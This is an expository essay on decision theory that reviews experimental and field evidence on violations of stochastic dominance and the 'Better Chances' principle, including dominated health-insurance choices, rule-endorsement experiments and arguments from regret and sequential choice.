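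Repeating a question provides another same-odds test. In *Stable Randomisation* (Agranov, Healy and Nielsen 2023), participants made the same choice 20 times at once and could vary their answers. A sizeable fraction did so even when one option dominated the other. If one of the 20 answers is picked at random to count, someone who chooses the dominating option 15 times has a 75% chance of getting it when she could have had it for certain. If she prefers that option, this violates Better Chances. In the UCLA experiment described earlier, almost nobody varied their answers on such questions, but there were only three repetitions. Some participants in the newer experiment stopped mixing in dominated options after an intervention, so at least some of this behaviour could be corrected.

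### Portfolios and price lists

Economists often measure attitudes to risk by asking people to divide a budget between two assets, one of which pays only in state X and the other only in state Y. Williams (2023), in *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance*, shows how such a choice can be dominated. Suppose the states are equally likely, a unit of asset X costs 0.4, a unit of asset Y costs 0.6, and the buyer has 12 to spend. She buys 7.5 units of X and 15 of Y, which uses the whole budget:

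0.4 × 7.5 + 0.6 × 15 = 12.

This gives her an even chance of 7.5 or 15. But she could have got the same chances by buying 15 units of X and 7.5 of Y, for only 10.5. The 1.5 left over would buy another 2.5 units of Y, giving her an even chance of 15 or 10.

More generally, a buyer makes a dominated choice if she buys less of the asset that is cheaper and at least as likely to pay, or more likely to pay and no more expensive. If the asset that is more likely to pay also costs more, no choice on the budget line is dominated, because each one would suit some attitude to risk.

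If state Y occurs, the dominated portfolio in the example pays 15 and the better portfolio pays 10. A buyer with a hunch that Y will occur might therefore want the dominated one, but stochastic dominance compares the portfolios using the given odds, regardless of which state produces each payoff.

When the two assets have equal prices but different odds, this task becomes a same-prize test. If X has a 60% chance of paying out and Y has a 40% chance, a person who buys 5 units of X and 10 of Y has a 40% chance of getting 10 and a 60% chance of getting 5. Buying 10 units of X and 5 of Y would cost the same and raise the chance of getting 10 to 60%.

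Williams compared violation rates across several such tasks, using data on 140 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. In two of the tasks, students used sliders to buy the assets. The price lists contained six choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The table also shows how often people would violate dominance if they answered at random.

| Task | Violations | Expected from random answers |
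|---|---|---|
| Point on a budget line | 13.4% | 38.8% |
| Sliders, with the option of keeping cash | 10.3% | 38.9% |
| Sliders, without that option | 10.8% | 38.8% |
| Price list in text | 8.2% | 90.4% |
| Price list shown as points on budget lines | 15.0% | 90.0% |

In a price list, the violation appears only when someone's answers are considered together. In the classic version by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, the safer lottery pays $2 or $1.60, the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10, and the chance of the larger prize in both lotteries rises from row to row. Most people begin with the safer lottery and switch once. Suppose someone instead picks the riskier lottery when the chance is 40% and the safer one when it is 60%, and is paid for one of these two rows, drawn at random. Reversing both answers would raise her chance of winning $3.85 from 20% to 30% and her chance of winning at least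 $1.60 from 70% to 80%, while her chance of winning at least $2 would stay at 50%. The reversed answers therefore dominate the ones she gave, even though she never turned down better odds of the same prize in any single row.

Most of the violations on the budget lines were small. Williams calls a violation major if the product of two logarithms is −1 or less. One measures how strongly prices and odds favour an asset, and the other how much of it the buyer holds relative to the other asset. Only about 1% of choices met this standard. It is a demanding one, though. For the portfolio of 7.5 and 15, the product is

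ln(0.6/0.4) × ln(7.5/15) ≈ −0.28,

so that choice counts as minor even though it gives up a tenth of the available average payout. At those prices, a major violation would require holding almost 12 times as much of the expensive asset as of the cheap one. But even with a cutoff of −0.05, which counts much smaller departures as major, more than half of the budget-line violations remain minor. Many students were evidently aiming for equal amounts of both assets, which guarantees the same payout in either state, and clicked slightly to the wrong side.

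About 14% of the students never violated dominance, while one did so in 16 of 38 opportunities. Williams notes that earlier studies had found violation rates from under 10% to around 50%, depending on the task and setting.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave a similar task to 1,182 Dutch adults. Each person divided points between two equally likely accounts 25 times, with different prices each time. The researchers scored each person by how much every budget would have to shrink to remove all the contradictions between that person's choices. A score of 1 means no contradictions, and the average was 0.881.

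This score ignores dominance. Somebody who always puts everything in the first account is perfectly consistent, even when the second account is much cheaper. To catch such choices, the researchers added a mirror image of every decision, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. Since the accounts are equally likely to pay, a person who respects dominance and has consistent preferences should treat the mirror image as the same decision. In the earlier example, the mirror image of the dominated portfolio costs 10.5 out of 12, so the two contradict each other until the budget shrinks to 87.5%. With the mirror images included, the average score fell to 0.733. (This is not a rate of violation, since a few bad choices can lower a person's score a great deal.)

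Scores were lower among women, older people and those with less education or income. In the basic score, which excludes the mirror images, the largest of these differences was 5.1 percentage points, between old and young. Choi and colleagues also found that, among households with similar incomes, education and other characteristics, those whose financial decision-maker had a basic score one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more wealth. The mirror-image score did not improve this prediction after they accounted for the basic score, so the link with wealth is better evidence about general consistency than about dominance.

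Dominance is harder to respect with three equally likely states instead of two. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, had people make 50 such choices and used the same kind of score. About 63% scored above 0.95 for consistency alone, but only 28% did so when their preferences also had to respect dominance, and nobody respected it perfectly. Even a person with only a 10% chance of violating dominance on each choice would get through all 50 without a violation about once in 200 attempts.

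About 16% scored above 0.95 for expected utility. Since expected utility implies Better Chances, more than half of the people who came close to respecting dominance must also have come close to satisfying Better Chances in this task. The usual way to improve on expected utility as a description of behaviour is to relax its independence axiom, which implies Better Chances, while keeping dominance. But Dembo and colleagues found that, for 85% of participants, violations of independence were smaller than violations of the supposedly more basic requirements of consistency and dominance.

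### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

Insurance provides a test with larger sums. A deductible is the amount a patient must pay for care before the insurance starts to pay. Suppose two hypothetical plans cover the same care in full once the patient has paid the deductible. The first has a $1,000 deductible and costs $1,200 a year in premiums, while the second has a $500 deductible and costs $1,800.

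| Medical bills in the year | Total cost, $1,000 deductible | Total cost, $500 deductible |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,200 | $1,800 |
| $500 | $1,700 | $2,300 |
| $1,000 or more | $2,200 | $2,300 |

The second plan costs $600 more in premiums and saves at most $500 in medical bills. It leaves the buyer worse off whatever care she needs, so no belief about her health could justify choosing it. This is a stronger defect than being stochastically dominated, which depends on the probabilities of the outcomes.

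Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied 23,894 employees of a US firm that offered many dominated health plans. The plans covered the same doctors and treatments and differed only in premiums and cost sharing. For nearly every plan with a lower deductible, the menu included an otherwise identical plan with a higher deductible that left the employee financially better off. Most employees nevertheless chose a dominated plan, and their excess spending equaled 24% of their premiums. Employees with low incomes were more likely to choose one, and most employees did not switch to a better plan the next year.

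Records of this sort contain people's choices but not their reasons. Some employees may have misunderstood deductibles, some may have found the menu too long to read, and others may have understood everything and still disliked the prospect of a large bill. That last motive could be sensible for someone with no savings, who may find an extra $50 a month in premiums easier to manage than a sudden $1,000 bill. The higher-premium plan is worse for her in every state if the outcome is her total cost for the year, but not if it also includes when she has to pay.

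The researchers therefore ran experiments with hypothetical choices. Dominated plans remained popular even on much simpler menus. People chose them mainly because they did not understand how health insurance worked, rather than because the original menu was long or because they had an informed wish to avoid high deductibles. This makes most of the violations look like mistakes, although the evidence about motives comes from hypothetical choices, unlike the evidence about money, which comes from real ones.

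Other firms also offer dominated plans. In *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor analysed a survey of US firms that offered both a high-deductible plan and a lower-deductible plan. They estimate that the high-deductible plan financially dominated the other at roughly half of these firms. At 65% of the firms, the high-deductible plan also had the lower maximum cost for the year. An employee at such a firm who picks the lower deductible because it looks safer is using the same kind of shortcut as Birnbaum's cautious students, who seem to have identified the "safe" gamble by a single feature without comparing it with the alternative.

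Choosing dominated insurance may also be part of a wider difficulty with money. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) examines how choosing a dominated health plan is linked to passing up an employer's retirement contributions among employees at a large public university between 2014 and 2017. A dislike of deductibles could explain the first choice but not the second, so a link between them is some reason to look for a common cause, such as inattention or poor financial knowledge. However, passing up the contributions is less clearly a violation of dominance, because employees usually have to lock away their own money to receive them.

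An agent can satisfy Better Chances and still choose a plan that is worse in every state. In the earlier example of weighted utility, an agent satisfied Better Chances everywhere but preferred an even chance of 0 or 1 to an even chance of 0 or 2. If the same coin settles both gambles, the gamble it preferred is never better and sometimes worse. The insurance data therefore count directly against dominance, but they count against Better Chances only if the same misunderstanding would lead people to turn down better odds.

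### Complexity, stakes and experience

These rates don't rise steadily with the amount of information shown, though they aren't strictly comparable because some count choices and others count people. The price list presented as text has 12 lotteries but produced fewer violations than Birnbaum's single comparison between a sure $8 and a gamble that paid at least as much. Shortening the insurance menu did little to reduce violations. Whether people choose in a way that leads them to compare the options state by state seems to matter more. A good layout makes that comparison easy, but people may still not make it.

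Small stakes can't be the whole explanation either, because the employees were losing real money every year. In the laboratory, larger stakes might make people more careful, or they might make people so excited that they slip more often. Birnbaum knows of no proper study that varies the incentives and also separates slips from true violations.

Experience may help when people can see what their choices cost them, but an employee who chooses a dominated plan receives no bill showing what she would have paid under the other one. This may be part of the reason so few switched. Practice also didn't stop two people from choosing Birnbaum's dominated gamble 60 times. The evidence from credit cards is more mixed. Choi and colleagues cite work by Sumit Agarwal and others on dominated uses of credit, especially in moving balances between cards, in which both younger and older borrowers made more mistakes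 than middle-aged ones. Younger borrowers may have had less practice, but if practice were all that mattered, older borrowers should have done best. Declining abilities or unfamiliar products may have outweighed what they had learned.

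## Experiments that let people reconsider

Some researchers have asked people directly whether they want their choices to respect dominance, which the studies that taught people to compare gambles ticket by ticket did not do. They show people a principle, point out which of their choices break it, and let them change their minds. This should separate mistakes from intentional violations, but the results are hard to interpret because many people neither correct the choice nor reject the principle.

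### Savage and the Allais problem

The best-known person to correct himself in this way was the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais presented him with two hypothetical choices, and Savage's answers broke his own theory. Savage later laid out a version of the problem as a draw from 100 tickets:

| Tickets | First choice, safer | First choice, riskier | Second choice, safer | Second choice, riskier |
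|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

When Savage first faced the Allais paradox, he preferred the sure $500,000 in the first choice and the riskier gamble in the second. The two choices differ only in the amount that both options pay on tickets 12 to 100. Savage's sure-thing principle says that such shared payoffs should not affect the choice, so he should have taken the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. He switched to the safer gamble in the second choice. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes his comment that in reversing his preference he had "corrected an error".

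Savage had a theory to defend, so his change of mind is weak evidence about anyone else. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people similar choices, then showed them written arguments for and against what they had chosen. Few people changed their answers. As Bayle, Dubois and Varaine note in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but Humphrey and Kruse obtained a similar result in 2024 with 147 students and real payments. Each student read an argument against their own choices. Of the 60 who had violated the sure-thing principle, 32 came to respect it, but 33 of the 87 who had respected it switched to violating it, so the number of violators went from 60 to 61.

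Arguments on either side can persuade many people, so a change of mind after reading one argument is weak evidence of what someone would accept after hearing both. These results also don't count directly against Better Chances, because the sure-thing principle is more demanding. Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, for example, satisfies Better Chances but allows Savage's original choices.

### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

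People may also change their answers to please the experimenter or to avoid embarrassment. In the 1960s Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed violations with his participants in person, which could easily have had this effect. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to reduce the pressure by letting people choose the principles for themselves. Their 110 participants, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

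1. They saw a series of rules, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries, and decided whether each rule should make a choice for them or whether they would rather choose for themselves.
2. They made 33 choices between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to provoke violations of the rules.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had picked and a choice they had made. They could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

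Any of these decisions could determine a participant's earnings, so a rule that sometimes picked a lottery she didn't want could cost her money.

Six of the rules were standard principles, including dominance and transitivity. The other six were their opposites, such as a rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C rather than A. On average, about 85% of participants endorsed each standard rule, and about 10% endorsed each opposite. But endorsing a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. Endorsers broke the standard rules 30% of the time, and other participants broke them 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

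The table shows how people dealt with the conflicts. The last two columns use data from the appendix to Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes*. One of these columns comes from a separate version of the experiment in which people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule.

| Response to a conflict | All six standard rules | Dominance | Dominance, with $1 charge | Opposite of dominance |
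|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the choice to fit the rule | 47% | 29% | 30% | 44% |
| Dropped the rule and kept the choice | 13% | 21% | 7% | 19% |
| Left both as they were | 37% | 49% | 62% | 38% |
| Other | 3% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Number of conflicts | 468 | 194 | 196 | 16 |

Across all six rules, people were more than three times as likely to change their choice as to drop the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that many violations are mistakes, though they warn against generalising too far.

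Their evidence is much weaker for dominance. Dominance was the most popular rule, endorsed by 90% of participants, but 85% of those who endorsed it chose at least one dominated gamble from four pairs built with Birnbaum's recipe. They then changed the choice only slightly more often than they dropped the rule. Of the 59 cases in which someone dropped a standard rule and kept the choice, 41 involved dominance.

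The $1 charge made people much less likely to reject the dominance rule but hardly affected how often they changed their choices. Most people who faced the charge left the conflict between the rule and their choices unresolved. This suggests that many of the rejections in the main version were not firmly held, although the two versions had different participants.

People were not more willing to revise their choices when the loss was larger. In the four dominance pairs, choosing the dominated gamble cost between 5 cents and $1.36 on average. Among people who had endorsed the rule, 59 chose the dominated gamble in the pair with the smallest loss, and 20 of them changed that choice. In the pair with the largest loss, 32 chose the dominated gamble and 8 of them changed. Higher stakes may have helped people notice the better gamble in the first place, or the pairs with larger losses may have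 been easier for other reasons.

Tiredness probably explains some of the unresolved conflicts. In the version with the $1 charge, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved the first time they could revise a given rule and 65% the last time. In the main version the rise was smaller, from 31% to 40%, and could be due to chance. Tiredness doesn't obviously explain why people left 49% of dominance conflicts unresolved but only 17% of transitivity conflicts, since the order was random.

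### The rule was really Better Chances

The rule that Nielsen and Rehbeck called "dominance" was Better Chances, in the one-way form that the AI textbook uses. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes how they presented it to participants. The rule took a person's choice between two lotteries, then picked whichever of two mixtures of those lotteries gave a higher chance of the one she had chosen. So 90% of participants wanted Better Chances to choose for them, whatever the lotteries were, and only 9% wanted the opposite rule.

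The instructions may have inflated this support. Nielsen and Rehbeck explained mixtures with an example in which someone who prefers black to grey also prefers a mix of black and grey to grey alone. They told participants that many people would find this rule desirable. The example is a special case of Better Chances, with q = 0.

A second problem is that the rule in the picture doesn't directly forbid the choices in the experiment. One of the four pairs was:

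| | Dominating gamble | Dominated gamble |
|---|---|---|
| $19 | 90% | 85% |
| $16 | 0% | 5% |
| $3 | 5% | 0% |
| $2 | 5% | 10% |

Applying Better Chances in one step requires two lotteries, black and grey, such that the dominating gamble is a mixture of them with more black and the dominated gamble is a mixture with less. Moving from the dominated to the dominating gamble removes the entire 5% chance of $16, so a black lottery any further in that direction would need a negative chance of $16. Similarly, a grey lottery beyond the dominated gamble would need a negative chance of $3. Black and grey must therefore be the two gambles themselves, and the rule implies only that a person who prefers the dominating gamble should choose it.

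Better Chances counts against choosing the dominated gamble only when combined with transitivity and some simple preferences about prizes, as in the argument about Birnbaum's root gamble. A participant who endorsed the picture and kept the dominated gamble had not contradicted herself in any single step. She could read on the screen which choice followed from the rule, but she might reasonably have failed to see why. This could be one reason people left so many of these conflicts unresolved.

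A better test would study people who prefer a mixture to both of its parts, as most of Prelec's students did, because their choices directly conflict with the pictured rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not include such a case. Their experiment therefore shows that people find Better Chances attractive in the abstract, but it doesn't show whether they would give up a taste for mixtures to satisfy it.

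### A dominated lottery that limits regret

Herweg and colleagues have a different objection to these gambles. They compare them to optical illusions, which trick people into violating dominance and so make mistakes likely by design. They wanted lotteries that someone might have a reason to choose even after seeing the dominance. For this they adapted a pair from a 1992 experiment by Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, in which 42% of 90 people had chosen the dominated lottery. A single random number settles both lotteries:

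| Chance | Dominating lottery | Dominated lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. The first has a 62% chance of paying at least €9, compared with 58% for the second, so it dominates. It pays 36 cents more on average, and it pays more than the second 62% of the time.

The dominating lottery's disadvantage is in the last row, where someone who chooses it has a 20% chance of getting nothing and knowing that the other lottery would have paid €30. If she chooses the dominated lottery, her worst possible regret is getting €9 when she could have had €30. If large regrets hurt much more than small ones, she may prefer the dominated lottery.

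Suppose she measures regret by the square of the money she missed and chooses the lottery with the lower expected regret. The totals are:

- dominating lottery: 0.18 × 9² + 0.20 × 30² ≈ 194.6
- dominated lottery: 0.20 × 21² + 0.42 × 9² ≈ 122.2

She therefore takes the dominated lottery. If she measured regret by the money missed, without squaring it, the totals would be 7.62 and 7.98, and she would take the dominating one. (Whether regret can justify the choice is a separate question, which comes up in the next section.)

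Event-splitting could also explain the result without regret. The table lists the dominating lottery's €0 twice and the dominated lottery's €9 twice, which alone could make the dominated lottery look better. In the TAX model, which doesn't include regret, the same settings as before give the dominated lottery a value of about €6.40 and the dominating one €4.96. When the branches with equal prizes are merged, the values become €6.55 and €6.73, so the dominating lottery has the higher value.

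Herweg and colleagues did try the merged display, with 112 people:

| Prize | Dominating lottery | Dominated lottery |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 38% | 42% |
| €9 | 42% | 38% |
| €30 | 20% | 20% |

Nobody chose the dominated lottery. This result fits the regret explanation, since the display no longer showed which prizes went together. It also fits event-splitting and the simplest explanation, that people could now see at a glance which lottery was better.

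Another comparison gives some reason to doubt that regret was the main cause. Earlier experimenters had found that regret effects become much weaker when the lotteries are described in words instead of in an aligned table. Herweg and colleagues gave 122 people an aligned table and 115 a verbal description, and found no significant difference in violations of dominance.

### Mistakes and intentional violations

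Those 237 people, mostly undergraduates in Bonn, took part in a revised version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. Herweg and colleagues left out the absurd opposite rules, which might have made the standard rules look better by comparison. They called the rules "choice assistants", partly because German students might feel obliged to follow a rule. They also let everyone revise, including people who had rejected a rule, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck had offered revisions only to people who had endorsed the rule they broke.

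This time the dominance principle was the ordinary one, stated in terms of the chance of receiving at least a certain amount. The other three principles included consistency and branch independence. Consistency requires people to treat two lotteries alike if they offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, even if the prizes fall on different numbers. Under branch independence, which is close to the sure-thing principle, replacing a prize that two lotteries share should not change the preference between them.

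Herweg and colleagues count a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the principle and revised her choices to fit it. They count it as intentional if she ended up rejecting the principle and still violated it. The last column gives intentional violations as a share of all violations in these two groups.

| Principle | Endorsed at the start | Violated at least once | Intentional share |
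|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 52% | 45% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 73% |
| Consistency | 54% | 40% | 75% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 40% | 91% |

Across all four principles, about 70% of the classified violations were intentional, but for dominance, mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common. As in Ohio, people who endorsed dominance were about as likely to violate it as those who didn't (52% compared with 54%).

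The percentages for dominance correspond to 124 violators. Of these, 41 corrected a mistake, 34 violated the principle intentionally, and 49, the largest group, gave no clear verdict. Some of those 49 endorsed dominance but kept a dominated choice, and others fixed their choices but declined to endorse the principle.

The definition of an intentional violation is also broad. A participant would count as an intentional violator if she turned down the dominance assistant because she likes to make her own decisions, chose a dominated lottery, and then clicked through the revision stage without changing anything. She could count as having made a mistake only if she actively changed a choice.

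This can't account for all 34 intentional violators. Only 22 people had both declined to endorse dominance at the start and violated it, so at least 12 of the 34 must have endorsed it first and rejected it later. These 12 or more people offer the clearest evidence of real disagreement with the principle. (Herweg and colleagues report that, among initial endorsers, 12.8% of the classified violations of dominance were intentional. That figure doesn't fit their other results, which imply at least 12 out of 53, or about 23%.)

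Even these people may not have changed their minds about the principle they first endorsed. Herweg and colleagues explained dominance with an example about ice cream. One sundae has one scoop of chocolate, and the other has one or two scoops depending on a coin toss. The second sundae can never turn out worse, so nobody could regret choosing it. But in the regret-based pair, the dominating lottery turns out worse 38% of the time. Someone could accept dominance in the ice cream case and realize, on seeing the lotteries, that she had never accepted it for cases where the dominating option can turn out worse.

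The figures for consistency suggest a similar disagreement. Only 54% of participants endorsed this principle, which is built into Thornley's definition of a lottery. A person who cares about regret wants to know which prizes of one lottery coincide with which prizes of the other, as well as the probability of each prize. She rejects an assumption behind both dominance and Better Chances, but she needn't think that a worse chance of a prize is ever attractive in itself.

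### What a revised choice shows

A person who changes her choice may have recognised a mistake, or she may just be following a rule she picked earlier. Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules help separate these explanations, because almost nobody has a good reason to change a choice to fit an absurd rule. If people change their choices to fit absurd rules as often as sensible ones, their revisions are poor evidence that they accept the sensible rules.

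Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original data rule by rule and changed the statistics so that people with many violations, and rules with many test questions, no longer had extra weight. People revised their choices significantly more often for a standard rule than for its opposite in only two of the six cases: transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second rule, a person who picks A from a menu of A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are available. Bayle and colleagues found no evidence that people saw their violations of dominance as mistakes.

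That finding rests on only 16 conflicts, from about ten people who had endorsed the opposite of dominance. They changed their choices in 7 of the 16, a higher rate than for dominance itself, but with so few cases the true rate could be much lower. The data don't show whether people regard violations of dominance as mistakes.

Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a larger experiment, with 500 people online, on the independence rule, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not change the preference between them. Independence implies Better Chances. When people's choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they changed those choices 31% of the time, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. Online participants may pay less attention than students in a laboratory, but these revisions give no sign that people gave independence more weight than its opposite.

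The same experiment included puzzles that measure whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. Participants with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% of cases and dropped the rule in 30%. If revising a choice were mainly a sign of better reasoning, we would expect the higher scorers to do it more often. Perhaps the more reflective participants had thought harder about their original choices, or were more willing to disagree with a rule that an experimenter had shown them.

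Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 451 people, but it tested only the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it has no direct bearing on dominance. People who had endorsed and broken that principle revised 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This supports the view that some violations of the principle are mistakes. The experiment also suggests caution about endorsements in general, since 51% of participants endorsed the opposite rule, which is hard to defend, compared with 12% earlier in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory.

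Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to revise because the rules are too complicated. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's version, the rules for dominance, independence and branch independence all used mixtures, and people may not have recognised a violation even when shown the explanation. Bayle and colleagues note that the result for consistency doesn't fit this account. Consistency was perhaps the simplest rule, requiring only that people make the same choice when a question is repeated, but it showed no clear effect either. However, very few people had endorsed its opposite, so the test had little chance of finding an effect.

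Other evidence suggests that people can come to accept principles about mixtures when the comparison is clear. Herweg and colleagues describe a study by Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball on retirement investments. People first chose between simple lotteries and, separately, between compound versions of them. When they later saw both versions together, they tended to revise their choices toward what independence requires. The researchers pointed out the inconsistency without stating the principle, so people were not simply obeying a rule they had endorsed.

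The merged display in Bonn provides a similar check for dominance. About 23% of the 112 people who saw it had declined to endorse the dominance principle, yet all 112 chose the dominating lottery in both dominance questions. Some of those who declined may have misunderstood the abstract statement or preferred to choose for themselves, and others may have objected to dominance only in cases where regret is possible.

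## Arguments over whether a dominated preference can be reasonable

Whether a preference that violates dominance or Better Chances is reasonable depends on the reasons for the two principles, and on whether anyone has a good reason to break them. People can keep a bad preference after reflection, or give up a good one because an experimenter showed them a rule, so how often they revise their choices can't settle the question.

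### Why chances should guide choice

In *Chance as a Guide to Life*, the philosopher Richard Bradley defends the principle that when a choice has one good and one bad possible outcome, you should choose the action that gives the good outcome the higher chance. Bradley notes that Michael Resnik's textbook on decision theory calls this principle Better Chances. For example, suppose two bets each cost $5, and one pays $10 if it rains heavily while the other pays $10 if it doesn't. If heavy rain is more likely than not, you should bet on the rain.

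Bradley derives the principle from three assumptions:

- You should rank actions by how much you want the chances that they bring about.
- The chance of an outcome given an action measures how effective the action is at producing that outcome.
- A higher chance of something good is better than a lower one.

The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. Bradley proves that, given the other two, it is equivalent to the Better Chances principle, so anyone who doubts the principle will doubt the assumption as well. Bradley also notes that all the main theories of choice under risk assume the principle. Rejecting it therefore means rejecting all of them, which is a strong reason to keep the principle but doesn't prove it.

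Arif Ahmed suggested a counterexample to Bradley. Armour improves a soldier's chance of surviving a battle, but an infallible oracle tells him he will either survive without armour or die wearing it. He should leave the armour at home, although it gives him the better chance. Bradley replies that a soldier who is certain he would die in armour shouldn't believe he has any chance of surviving in it. This seems right, and in any case the example is about what counts as a chance and gives nobody a reason to want a lower chance of something good.

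With more than two outcomes, Bradley derives stochastic dominance by adding the assumption that people should maximise expected utility. That assumption is much stronger than dominance, so the derivation won't persuade anyone who doubts expected utility. One of Bradley's examples also shows how easily we can overestimate which choices dominance settles. A disease will infect 80% of people and kill 10% of those it infects. A vaccine prevents infection but carries a 15% risk of side effects that are worse than surviving the disease. Bradley says vaccination gives the higher chance of doing at least as well as each possible outcome. But the chance of doing at least as well as surviving an infection is 85% with the vaccine and 92% without it, so neither choice dominates. Vaccination is probably still right, because it removes an 8% chance of death, but that depends on how much worse death is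 than the side effects.

Bradley's principle is also narrower than Thornley's, which applies to lotteries as well as fixed outcomes. It is hard to see why anyone would want a lower chance of a fixed good outcome. But if X and Y are lotteries, moving probability from Y to X changes the spread of possible results, and someone may care about that spread. Thornley's version therefore needs more support than the idea that a higher chance of something good is better.

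### One lottery under two descriptions

Most people who choose G− over G+ in the merged display choose G+ once the branches are split. The two displays show the same lotteries, so these people don't have a stable preference between the lotteries. Their choices violate the reduction principle, stated in *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987), that preferences between uncertain acts should depend only on the probabilities of their outcomes.

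A dishonest dealer could exploit such a person:

1. She holds G+. The dealer shows her the merged display, and she pays ten cents to swap G+ for G−.
2. The dealer shows her the split display, and she pays ten cents to swap back.

She now holds the gamble she started with and has twenty cents less. The scheme works only if her preferences are strong enough that she will still pay the fee, and if she acts on each display without noticing that both show the same lotteries. Once she notices, she will presumably stop. She would then need to decide which preference to keep, and she can't do that on grounds of consistency alone.

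Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) argue in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that if a person chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, at least one of the choices has to change, but to know which one, we need to find an error in how she formed a particular preference. In Birnbaum's gambles, we can find such an error in the preference for G−, but nothing comparable in the preference for G+. Most people who choose G− have the odds wrong, and the split display shows that G+ pays at least as much as G− on every ticket.

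The argument doesn't apply to the minority who choose G− in both displays. Their choices are consistent, so the only objection to them is that they violate dominance.

### Paying to avoid a choice

People who violate Better Chances may be open to a different kind of exploitation, even if they always recognise when two lotteries are the same. In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) describes a sequence of choices that can be adapted to the cautious risk-weighted agent from earlier, who prefers X to Y but prefers Y to an even chance of either. Let Y be a sure $10 and X an even chance of $44 or nothing. The agent values X at $11 and the even mixture of X and Y at $7.75.

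1. The agent can take $9 and leave, or stay for a coin toss.
2. If it stays and the coin lands tails, it gets $10.
3. If it stays and the coin lands heads, it chooses between $10 and X.

The agent can predict that it would choose X after heads, because it values X at $11. Staying would then give it the mixture, which it values at $7.75, so it takes the $9. But it could have had $10 for certain by staying and choosing the $10 after heads, so it has in effect paid a dollar to avoid having to choose.

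The argument rests on several assumptions. A strict preference must hold despite a small enough loss (Gustafsson's Continuity of Strict Preference). The agent must look ahead and predict its own later choices. At every point, it must avoid any plan that it ranks below another available plan (Gustafsson's Principle of Prospect Guidance). Rational preferences must never force anyone to break a rule of rationality in any possible situation, however contrived (the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability).

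Gustafsson's simplest argument needs only the last two of these principles and no fee. Suppose the agent faces only the coin toss. Before the toss, it ranks the plan of choosing $10 after heads above the plan of choosing X. After heads, it ranks X above $10. Whichever plan it follows, it ranks the other one higher either before the toss or after heads.

The same argument covers every strict reversal of Better Chances. When p > q, the lotteries pX + (1 − p)Y and qX + (1 − q)Y both give X with probability q and Y with probability 1 − p. With the remaining probability p − q, the first gives X and the second gives Y. Someone who prefers X to Y but prefers the second lottery therefore wants Y in that remaining case when she considers the lottery as a whole, but wants X once she is in that case.

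People who like mixtures face the same conflict. Most of Prelec's students preferred a 34% chance of $20,000 to a 17% chance of $30,000, but liked a mixture with a 1/17 share of the second gamble better than either. Suppose such a student has the $20,000 gamble, draws one of 17 balls, and may switch to the $30,000 gamble only if the ball is red. Before the draw, she wants to plan to switch, but she knows that if she draws the red ball, she will prefer not to. She might therefore pay somebody to switch for her automatically, although she could switch herself for free.

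### Regret as part of the outcome

In the Bonn experiment, participants could choose a dominated lottery that avoided the risk of winning nothing when the other lottery would have paid €30. For someone who cares about regret, getting €0 when she could have had €30 is worse than just getting €0. If regret counts as part of the outcome, the lottery she turned down no longer dominates the one she chose. Her preference then conflicts with the assumption that only money matters, but it doesn't violate dominance.

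This defence has a cost, because the regret that comes with a lottery depends on which lottery she turned down. Suppose one ticket out of three decides all of these payoffs:

| Ticket | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| 2 | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| 3 | $30 | $10 | $20 |

The three lotteries have identical odds. Someone who measures regret by squares, as in the earlier example, would choose A over B, because A pays $10 less than B on two tickets (total squared regret 200), whereas B pays $20 less than A on one (total 400). By the same calculation, she would choose B over C and C over A, so her preferences form a circle. She would still choose A over B if every prize in B were a dollar higher, although B would then dominate A.

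She can reply that "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" are different outcomes, so her preferences only look circular. This reply is consistent, but it means we can learn nothing from her choice between A and B about how she should choose when C is available.

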